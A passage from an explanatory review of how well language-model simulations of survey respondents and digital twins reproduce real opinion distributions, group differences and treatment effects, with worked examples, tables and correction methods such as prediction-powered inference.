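Huang and colleagues therefore limit the sample size. They take questions with known human answers, calculate the simulation's range for increasingly large samples, and stop before the ranges miss the human answer too often. For yes-or-no questions, this limit is an estimate of how many real people would give as much information as the simulation. The limit applies only to questions that resemble the ones they tested.

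Wang, Wang and colleagues reported the same pattern in real data in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (September 2026). They tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and Chinese social media reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. As they added simulated people, the distance between the simulated and real distributions fell quickly, then levelled off above zero at around 50 to 100 people. When they instead drew samples of real answers from the same pool, the distance kept falling towards zero as the samples grew.

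One of their immigration examples, from the model Qwen3-235B, gives the shares for all five answers. The shorter profiles contained an eighth of the available facts about each person, and the longer ones a quarter.

| Answer | Real people | Simulated, shorter profiles | Simulated, longer profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad (1) | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad (2) | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad (3) | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
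| Quite good (4) | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good (5) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Average | 3.23 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Total variation distance from real people | – | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With the shorter profiles, the gaps between the real and simulated shares are 1.7, 15.7, 13.7, 4.0 and 4.3 points. Half their sum is 19.7 points, so the distance is 0.20, and about a fifth of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real shares. Chance can't explain a distance that large in a big sample. A random sample of 100 real people would typically be about 0.07 away from the full distribution, and a sample of 1,000 would be about 0.02 away.

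The averages differ by only 0.17 on the five-point scale because most of the misplaced answers are one step off. With the longer profiles, the gap between the averages narrows to 0.06 because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the distance rises to 0.22. A researcher who checked only the averages would conclude that the extra facts had greatly improved the simulation.

In this example, the simulated answers from the shorter profiles vary as much as real people's, with a standard deviation of 1.07 for both. The average is also roughly right, but too few simulated people answer in the middle and too many answer "quite bad". Making simulated people less alike would therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

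The longer profiles did help the model predict individuals. But across their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that individual accuracy and fit to the population moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps where they added facts. Each addition tended to help less than the one before. The most informative fifth of the facts contained about half of the predictive information, so a few well-chosen facts can be more useful than a long biography.

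### Instant noodles

All but one of those subjects came from published surveys, which the models may have seen in training. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, reduced this risk by using an unpublished experiment. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined doing a weekly shop under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands of instant noodles. Each time, they said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Moon and colleagues put the same questions to ten models, using personas based on the respondents.

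The models matched human brand choices well. For seven of the ten models, the pattern of choices across the promotions had a correlation above 0.8 with the human pattern, and the highest correlation was 0.96. The task was easier than it sounds, because the prompt stated how strongly each person preferred each brand and which brand was on promotion. A model could do well by starting with those preferences and moving some buyers to the promoted brand.

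In predicting whether people would buy any noodles, no model had a smaller average error than the overall human purchase rate. Four models predicted a purchase under every promotion. This was nearly right, since real people bought noodles about 95% of the time, but these predictions couldn't be used to identify which promotions worked.

The number of packs was harder to predict. Moon and colleagues measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured how purchases varied across promotions fairly well (a correlation of 0.77), but its answers were 1.47 packs away from the human ones. A baseline that ignored the promotions and repeated the overall human distribution for each one was only 0.64 packs away, and no model beat it. A second baseline, which assumed that everybody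 bought the human average for each promotion, was 2.67 packs away. Nine of the ten models scored closer to this baseline than to the first.

The winning baseline had a large advantage because it used the real answers. It was also unusually hard to beat because the promotions had only modest effects. A company with no data of its own couldn't use that baseline, but it might still learn from the models which promotion favours which brand. The models would give it a poor idea of how many customers would stock up and how many would buy a single pack.

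Asking the models to reason first made the match worse, whereas step-by-step reasoning had reduced the error in Verasight's poll. The form of the question may explain the difference. Verasight asked for the probability of every answer, an estimate that reasoning can improve, while Moon and colleagues asked for a single choice, and a written argument tends to favor one answer.

### Repairs

In distribution-first simulation, a researcher asks the model how the whole population would divide on a question, then assigns answers to the individual characters. In Özkan's version, each character's answer depends on how common that answer should be overall and how well it suits the character's profile. If the model predicts that 30% of the population would oppose a policy, about 30% of the characters will oppose it, mostly those whose profiles suit that answer. The method needs only one call to the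 model per question, however many characters there are.

Asking for the whole distribution makes use of the fact that assistants are better at describing a distribution than at acting it out. When Grief-Albert and colleagues did this, the three assistants' average distances fell to between 0.19 and 0.29, and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, reached 0.14. Özkan found that it improved the fit by 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three families of models. But it also made the spread too wide, raising it from 40–56% of the human level to 126–137%. Narrowing the distribution without moving its average brought the spread down to 111%.

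The characters add nothing to the accuracy of the overall estimate. If the model's description of the public is wrong, they reproduce the error. They are useful when a researcher needs individuals, for example to see how different groups divide, and the evidence for this use is weaker. When Özkan changed a detail that should have affected people's opinions, the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49 points. The method's estimate for the past election was 0.05 away from the official result, closer than survey respondents' own reports, but the result was well known before the model's training ended, and Özkan attributes the success to recall.

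Bang and colleagues try to make the personas differ in stable ways. They randomly assign each one a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and, unless it follows politics closely, some opinions that differ from its party's. These differing opinions reflect a long-standing finding in political science that people who pay little attention to politics form their views issue by issue. The researchers also make each persona answer consistently and adjust the totals to match survey results for each party.

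At 90% of human consistency, this method reproduced the correlations between people's opinions better than six other kinds of persona in all six tests on two open models. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples, and it brought only partial gains on GPT-6.1-Sol. Random traits can also make a simulated public disagree about as much as a real one without indicating which real people disagree.

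A more thorough repair is to change the model itself. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, replace the written persona with small sets of numerical adjustments, called modules, that they add to the model's internal numbers. They first train one module on survey questions with random answers, so that it learns how to answer a survey without learning any opinions. They then use real answers to train a module for each demographic value, such as each country and each age group. To simulate a particular kind of person, they add up the relevant modules:

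adjusted model = original model + survey module + Σ (weight × demographic module)

The weights, one for each characteristic, are also learned from the data. Because the modules can be recombined, eight characteristics with four possible values each would need only 32 demographic modules, whereas training a separate module for every combination would take 65,536.

When a small model, Ministral 3 8B, was given written personas, its simulated answers to the World Values Survey differed from the real ones by an average of 23% of the scale's length. The modules reduced this gap to 13%, and it was just as small for combinations of characteristics missing from the training data. They also raised accuracy on individual answers from 39% to 48%. On a second collection of surveys, however, a method that has the same model write backstories matched the real distributions slightly better than the modules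 did.

An error of 13% is still more than a full point on a ten-point question. Adding up modules assumes that being young, for example, shifts opinion in much the same way in every country and religion, and training the modules together can only partly correct for that. Every module also needs real answers to learn from, so the method can fill in a combination of characteristics that a survey missed, but it can't simulate a country that nobody has surveyed.

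## When does a persona become a caricature of its group?

A simulated public can have the same overall variance as the real one and still misrepresent who disagrees with whom. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. The real groups average 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The simulated groups average 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. Both publics have an overall average of 50 and a total variance of 425, so a researcher who checked only those two figures would find no difference.

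The fault appears when the researcher uses the law of total variance to separate the differences between the groups from those within them.

Each real group's average is 5 points from 50, so the variance is 5² = 25 between groups and 20² = 400 within them. Each simulated group's average is 20 points from 50, so the variance is 20² = 400 between groups and 5² = 25 within them. Group membership therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation among real people (25 ÷ 425) and about 94% among simulated people (400 ÷ 425).

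If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the second group will rate the policy higher than a random member of the first about 64% of the time. In the simulation this happens almost every time, which exaggerates a slight difference between the groups.

A persona is a caricature when it exaggerates what sets its group apart and loses the differences between the group's members. Either fault alone raises the between-group share:

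| Public | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Variance between | Variance within | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45 and 55 | 20 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| Full caricature | 30 and 70 | 5 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Right gap, members too alike | 45 and 55 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Gap too wide, members varied | 30 and 70 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

The last two publics have the same share for opposite reasons, so reporting both variances as well as their ratio helps tell them apart. Pew's twins seem to have had both faults, since they widened the gaps between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

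### Caricature in free text

The variance split needs numerical answers from the model and from real people to compare them with. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) looked for caricature in written answers without human data. They had GPT-4 write 100 forum comments for each combination of 15 personas, such as "a Hispanic person" or "a conservative", and subjects ranging from health to abortion. They also had it answer opinion questions in an interview.

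For each combination, they collected two sets of comparison texts, one in which an unspecified "person" wrote about the topic and one in which the persona wrote without a topic. The first of their two tests was for individuation, meaning that a simple classifier could distinguish the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews it was right more than 95% of the time.

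This alone isn't a fault, since groups do sometimes think differently. The second test was for exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues found the words that set the two comparison sets apart and used them to define a scale running from the topic to the persona. They then measured the average position (a) of each set of texts on it:

exaggeration = (a of persona on topic − a of topic alone) ÷ (a of persona alone − a of topic alone)

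A score of 0 means the persona sticks to the topic as closely as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it writes as though its identity were the only topic. GPT-4's non-binary persona, for example, tended to discuss identity when the topic was computers and electronics. In the forum comments, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, perhaps because broad topics leave more room to write about identity.

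This measure can miss a stereotype that also appears in the comparison texts. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no assigned topic, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had a low caricature score. Cheng and colleagues had no human comments for comparison, so a high score doesn't prove that real members of the group write differently.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether models' answers are closer to those of a group's members or to those of outsiders imagining how a member would answer. It covers four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another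 group would.

Wang and colleagues expected language models answering as a member of a group to resemble outsiders imitating that group more than its actual members. People seldom state their race or disability when they write about something else, so text that names a group often comes from somebody outside it. One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America. The researchers compared the answers from four models using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers call this misportrayal. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model apologised for being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the border.

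On political questions, the effect persisted for non-binary people and people with impaired vision but was much weaker for White people. It was absent when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. Using a name instead of a label helped in some cases. For example, a persona called Darnell Pierre often sounded more like real Black men than one described as "a Black man".

Splitting the variance in ratings into between-group and within-group parts can't detect misportrayal. If both simulated groups rated everything 20 points too high, both parts would still be correct.

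Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure, a pattern they call flattening. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Post-training is a more likely cause of this fault than the basic training method, which they blame. They say the basic method rewards a model for producing the most likely text, and they expect the fault to last as long as the method does. But a text predictor gets the best training score by giving every possible continuation its true probability, including the unlikely ones. The text predictor that Ziaei followed through its training varied more than real people and lost that variety in post-training. All four models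 in this study had also been through some form of post-training.

### Two hours with an interviewer

Most of these personas were only a label, so the model had little to go on except the group. A digital twin gives the model much more information about one person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and their views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

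In a version of the study revised in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the survey. With demographic facts alone, it was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% it would have scored by giving everyone the most common answer. Its accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview and 72.8% with both the interview and the person's other survey answers. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between a demographic persona and the person's own consistency.

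Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Some of the twins' accuracy comes from finding what a person has already said, which is legitimate but won't help on a subject the person never mentioned. Removing a random 80% of each two-hour interview's transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

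The twins were less like caricatures too:

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |

The squared correlation with ideology is roughly equivalent to the between-group share. Ideology accounts for about 7% of the variation in a typical attitude among real people, 32% among demographic personas and 14% among the fuller twins. A liberal demographic persona therefore holds liberal views on nearly everything, while real liberals are more mixed. The twins are closer to the people they represent, but ideology still accounts for about twice as much of the variation in their attitudes.

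Some of that excess may be a usual effect of making one best guess per person. A conventional statistical model that predicted each answer from the person's other survey answers also produced too little spread (0.85) and attitudes that were too closely correlated.

The most direct test for stereotyping is whether a twin's answers are closer to those of the person it models or to those of a demographic persona. Park and colleagues also built personas from a short paragraph that each participant had written about themselves. These personas agreed with the demographic persona 75% of the time and with the person only 60%. Twins built from both the interview and the survey agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic persona, 73% to 69%.

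Three of the researchers, including Park, founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before the company existed but revised the study afterwards.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews and published the data. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions, including personality tests, arithmetic problems, economic games and classic experiments on biased judgment. The researchers held back 88 questions, mostly from the experiments and a study of prices, and built twins from the rest. The last session repeated the 88 questions to measure how consistently people answered.

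They scored each answer by how close it was:

accuracy = 1 − (gap between the two answers ÷ range of possible answers)

On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, answering 6 instead of 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the people's score.

### Accurate twins, weak correlations

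In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers later invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. They gave the same questions to twins built from GPT-4.1 and each person's full set of earlier answers. The result was much less favorable, with an average correlation between twins and people of only 0.20.

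This doesn't contradict the earlier accuracy figure. The twins' accuracy in the new studies was actually slightly higher, at about 75%. But this time Peng and colleagues also measured what a model could achieve with less information:

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
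| Model given 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Model given all the earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

A twin could have achieved almost all of the accuracy without any information about the person, because most answers to most questions are fairly close together. Suppose a quarter of people answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A twin that always answers 4 will be off by half a point on average, for an accuracy of 92%, although its answers don't reflect how any person differs from the rest.

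Correlation measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar demographics who rate a feeling at 2 and 4. Twins based only on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on fuller profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so both methods are equally accurate, but only the fuller profiles preserve the order of the two people's ratings. Twins like these could help a company decide which customers to approach first, even if the predicted ratings were no more accurate than a generic guess.

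Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality, but it isn't comparable to the 0.20 because they calculated it within each person, across five traits. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than anxious, so a model can do well by predicting what people are generally like, and demographic personas already reached 0.73. For twins built from interviews alone, this correlation was 0.83. When Park and colleagues instead compared people with each other on each trait, it fell to 0.56, against 0.86 for people's own repeated answers.

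In the economic games, the interview twins' correlation across people was 0.11, but people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44. Some of the 164 outcomes may be similarly unstable, so it would be unfair to judge the 0.20 against a perfect score of 1.

Rich information raised exact matches on the General Social Survey by 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' work but left accuracy almost unchanged in Peng and colleagues' new studies. This is probably because the information Park and colleagues collected was more relevant to what they predicted. They asked people about their lives and views and then predicted more of their views, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests and arithmetic problems to predict, among other things, what people thought of hiring by algorithm.

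A test with conventional statistical models supports this. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each outcome, using the earlier answers and up to 650 other participants' responses to the question. The correlation between these models' predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29, so the earlier answers apparently contained little information about these outcomes. The language model did about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 people, which is respectable given that it was shown no answers to the new questions.

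Better language models might still get more from the same information. Peng and colleagues found that using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, and their best set-up reached only 0.23. But they did not test Claude Opus 5.5, the later model that Park and colleagues used.

They describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Too little individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own.
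- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers of twins given only demographic facts.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** They were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality.** They knew too much and reasoned too well. They also failed to show the usual preference for a default option in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because they had read about it.

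The comparisons behind the first two probably overstate the problem. Two answers from one model share its tendencies, while a human answer includes some randomness that no twin could predict. So a twin could be closer to another twin than to the person it imitates, even if it used that person's information well. When Park and colleagues repeated these tests, their twins built from interviews and surveys were closer to the people they imitated than to either a demographic persona or a model given no information about them. These twins had much more relevant information, so both results may be right.

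### Earlier answers about retirement

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving agents relevant information about the people they simulate. Most of the researchers work for the insurer AXA. They used a small open model, Qwen 3 14B, to simulate 5,461 respondents from France, Germany and Spain to a European survey of people over 50. One set of agents received seven demographic facts about each person. The other also received about 175 of the person's answers on health, work, money and family, excluding only the answer to be predicted.

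Across 15 questions, including the earlier answers in the prompt reduced the average total variation distance from 0.42 to 0.28. Questions such as general health and the need for help with medical instructions improved most, while those on depression and changes in memory did not improve. The test was fairly easy because closely related questions stayed in the prompt.

The demographic agents avoided extreme answers. When real people were asked whether they would still be working full-time after 63, one cluster thought it very unlikely and another very likely. The demographic agents gave middling answers, while agents given earlier answers came closer to reproducing the two clusters.

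In a separate test on American respondents, Garzón and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to estimate how much of the variation in agents' answers lay between age and gender groups. On retirement saving, the share was 17% for agents given only demographic facts and 6% for those given earlier survey answers. On willingness to take financial risks, the shares were 10% and 2%. Answers from the agents given earlier survey answers also varied more overall on three of the four subjects, but less on financial risk.

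The added answers made the agents less dependent on their groups, but Garzón and colleagues had no human answers for this test, so these figures don't show whether the resulting level of dependence is realistic. A share of 2% could be too low.

Giving the agents more information did not make them as ignorant as real people either. Asked how much €2,000 would become after two years at 10% interest, nearly all the demographic agents correctly answered €2,420. The agents given more information made a few human mistakes, such as forgetting to add interest on the interest, but far fewer than people did, and they did not reproduce the "don't know" answers that some people gave.

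### An official known only from public text

An analyst can't interview a rival country's defence minister for two hours or ask the minister to repeat a survey two weeks later. The analyst has to rely on speeches, votes, press interviews and what other people have written. A twin built from this material should do best on positions the minister has already stated, because the model can find or infer them much as it did in Park and colleagues' transcripts.

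When the record doesn't cover a question, the model has to rely on the minister's party, office and country, and the result may be a caricature. Suppose the minister belongs to the second group in the opening example. About 40% of its real members rate the policy below 50, but almost none of its simulated members do, and running the simulation more times would not correct this.

A model could also easily misportray an official by reproducing an outsider's view, because journalists, opponents and foreign analysts write much of the text about officials. Using the official's own words may help, but speeches are written for an audience, and officials have reasons not to reveal what they would concede.

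Even a frank account of someone's views may not predict what they will do. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where choices affected how much money people received, interviews and survey answers predicted those choices no better than demographic facts did. None of the twins beat a guess that everyone would make the average choice. Games played by ordinary Americans for small sums are very different from a military crisis, but they are the closest of the tests here to a decision with consequences.

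An analyst can check whether the minister's record affects the simulation by running it again with only the office, party and country. If the answers stay the same, as they did when researchers described advisers in the Taiwan game as pacifists or sociopaths, the record has added nothing. If they change, the record may not have made them more accurate, so the analyst still needs to compare them with decisions the minister made after the model's training ended.

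## Can simulated people predict how a public will react to a policy?

A government that is thinking of adding a rebate to an unpopular fuel tax mainly wants to know how many people the rebate would win over. A simulation can get that right and still be wrong about how popular the tax is. Suppose 50% of the public supports the tax without a rebate and 58% supports it with one, and the simulation overstates support by 12 points both times. It will show 62% and 70%. Both figures are wrong, but the difference between them is the correct 8 points, because subtraction removes an error that the two figures share:

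simulated effect = real effect + (error with the rebate − error without it)

An error cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same with and without the rebate. It may differ because real people may skim the leaflet about the rebate or not believe it, while a model processes every word. If the simulation overstated support by 12 points without the rebate and 20 points with it, it would show an effect of 16 points when the real effect was 8. Homogenisation can also hide an effect completely. If every simulated person already supported the tax without the rebate, the rebate would seem to do nothing.

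Comparisons between groups are riskier still, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Suppose supporters of two parties both give $20 to a charity on average, and a model predicts $22 for one party and $18 for the other. Its average error is zero, but it predicts a $4 gap that doesn't exist. A persona that caricatures its group makes this kind of mistake. High accuracy doesn't prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

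### Seventy survey experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the experimental material, then compared the average responses between versions. Across 476 treatment effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters.

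Leakage can't explain this. A revised version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, also found a high correlation for studies that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The model must have been generalising from what it knew about similar arguments and audiences.

But predictions can correlate perfectly with real effects and still be too large. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, which would matter to a finance ministry deciding whether a rebate would win over enough people to justify its cost.

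The 0.85 also comes from experiments on many different subjects, and telling a strong effect on one subject from a weak effect on another is probably easier than ranking a dozen similar messages. The *Nature* version includes a test closer to this harder task, using 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the original predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, which test people in ordinary life, and with differences in effects between demographic groups.

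Overestimation can also make ineffective interventions look effective. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui, Li and Zhou used language models to replicate 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had shown none.

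Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed messages work. At those rates, a simulation would show a significant effect for about 16 of the 20 good messages and 66 of the 80 useless ones, so a message that passed would be no more likely to work than one chosen at random. The real situation is probably better, because both rates are maximums and may come from different models, and some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a significant result in a simulation is weak evidence, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by adding simulated people. Ranking the messages by predicted effect should be more informative.

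Policies often affect some groups more than others, and the replication was much less successful at reproducing such differences. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Hullman and colleagues report that the success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

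### From attitudes to behaviour

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also predict effects more accurately. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. One intervention described the scientific consensus, and another had people write a letter to a future generation. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, people earned by doing a task for the environment. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated every participant.

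On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as those of two conventional statistical models, which were off by 23 to 24. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 or 4.4 for the statistical models.

The statistical models' error may be close to the lowest possible. Li and Ji compared effects separately for each country, with only about 80 participants per intervention. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 80 would differ by about 3 points on average by chance, even if the intervention had no effect. This noise makes it harder to find a link between realism and accuracy. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

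The more worrying result is that choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers can make the predicted effects less accurate. Researchers usually don't know the real treatment effect, so they choose the prompt whose answers look most like real people's. Li and Ji did the same, using only people who had received no intervention. The prompt they chose gave the model six real answers from similar people. It made individual answers more accurate, but it made the predicted effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error on tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt, which had the model work through a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, improved the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing by realism would not have reliably identified it.

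Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with tree planting, but among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people the correlation was 0.39. Li and Ji think the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes. When they reversed the persuasive force of three interventions, GPT-4o-mini's overestimates of the effects on attitudes generally shrank, but its predicted effects on tree planting moved in no consistent direction. The link between attitudes and behaviour can't be the whole problem, however, because the prompt that improved the predicted effects also raised the correlation between belief and tree planting to 0.75.

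All three models were small and are now old, so a current model might predict the effects better. A pollster would still need to check its predictions against real effects, because a model can give realistic answers and still get the effects wrong.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a broader test. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to gambling choices and moral dilemmas, and compares predicted shares of answers with real ones, but it doesn't test treatment effects. A model's score is the percentage by which it reduces the total variation distance from people's answers, compared with dividing the answers equally. If 80% of people say yes, an equal split is 0.30 away from the truth, and a model that predicts 62% is 0.18 away and scores 40. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Models generally did best at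 predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting what people would choose to do.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 text predictors with the assistants built from them. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. This is a problem for policy work, because governments have little reason to simulate reactions to policies that nearly everyone supports. Scores rose with model size and correlated closely with performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so newer models probably do better overall. Training on data from experiments may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies they had not seen.

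### A housing project near home

Simulations of opinion on affordable housing show that a model can predict an effect well and still misrepresent the people whose answers produce it. Many people support new housing in general but not next door. Homeowners, who may worry about their property values, tend to object more than renters. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open models with 843 Americans from a 2024 survey experiment. Each person rated their support for a project from 1 to 4, once when it was two miles from their home and once when it was an eighth of a mile away.

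Moving the project closer lowered average support by 0.465 points. The drop was 0.285 points larger among owners than among renters, and Cai and colleagues tested whether the models could reproduce this difference. They decided in advance that a model would pass if its result was within 0.20 points of the human figure, after allowing for uncertainty. Only Qwen 2.5 14B passed, with a difference of 0.242. Llama 3.1 8B's simulated renters objected more than its simulated owners, and Mistral 7B's simulated people liked the project better when it was closer.

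Qwen's success depended on errors that offset each other. The table shows how much larger the drop in support was among owners than among renters in each political group.

| Group | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average of the three | 0.285 | 0.242 |

A planner who used the simulation to find where opposition would be strongest would expect Republican owners and renters to react almost identically, but the real gap between them was the largest of any group. Qwen's simulated people were also far too alike, with about a tenth of the variance of real answers within a typical group. On the two local questions, the total variation distance between simulated and real answers averaged 0.56, whereas two samples of real people of the same size would have been about 0.10 apart.

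The order of the questions also affected Qwen's answers. Its owner-renter difference was roughly 0.06 when the question about the nearby project came first and 0.43 when it came second. Among real people, the order made no detectable difference. Qwen's average matched the human figure only because it combined two quite different results, neither of which was close to that figure.

The test was also fairly generous. Its margin of 0.20 is 70% of the human effect, and Qwen would have failed with a margin of 0.10. With eight models in the comparison, one might have come close by luck. Passing a test on one average effect doesn't show that a model can predict other effects or the responses of particular groups, so a planner who needs to know about Republican homeowners has to check the model's prediction for that group.

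### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A pollster can remove a simulation's average error without knowing what causes it. The method, prediction-powered inference, requires a small sample of real people whose answers the model has also predicted:

corrected estimate = simulated average + average human-minus-simulated gap among people for whom both exist

Suppose 62% of a large simulated sample supports a policy. A pollster then interviews 400 real people and finds that 55% support it, while the model predicts that 63% of them would. The model overestimates support in this group by 63 − 55 = 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

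The model's contribution is clearer if the sum starts with the interviews, which alone give 55%. The model predicted 63% for the 400 people interviewed and 62% for the population, which suggests that the 400 were slightly more favourable than the public as a whole. Subtracting that one point gives 54%. If the model had been 20 points too high for everybody, both predictions would have risen equally and the answer would still be 54%.

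The correction works even when the model is inaccurate, but the 400 people and the large sample must represent the same population. Wei and Zhu (2026) note in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the correction can't fix bias in the survey itself. If supporters of the policy are more willing to be interviewed, for example, the corrected estimate of support will still be too high.

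How much the simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individuals. If it can't tell supporters from opponents, a one-point difference between its two averages says little about whether the sample was unusual. Pollsters can therefore apply only part of the adjustment:

corrected estimate = human average − weight × (simulated average among people interviewed − simulated average in the large sample)

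The example used a weight of 1. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the number of interviews that would give the same precision without a simulation is:

effective sample size = number interviewed ÷ (1 − correlation²)

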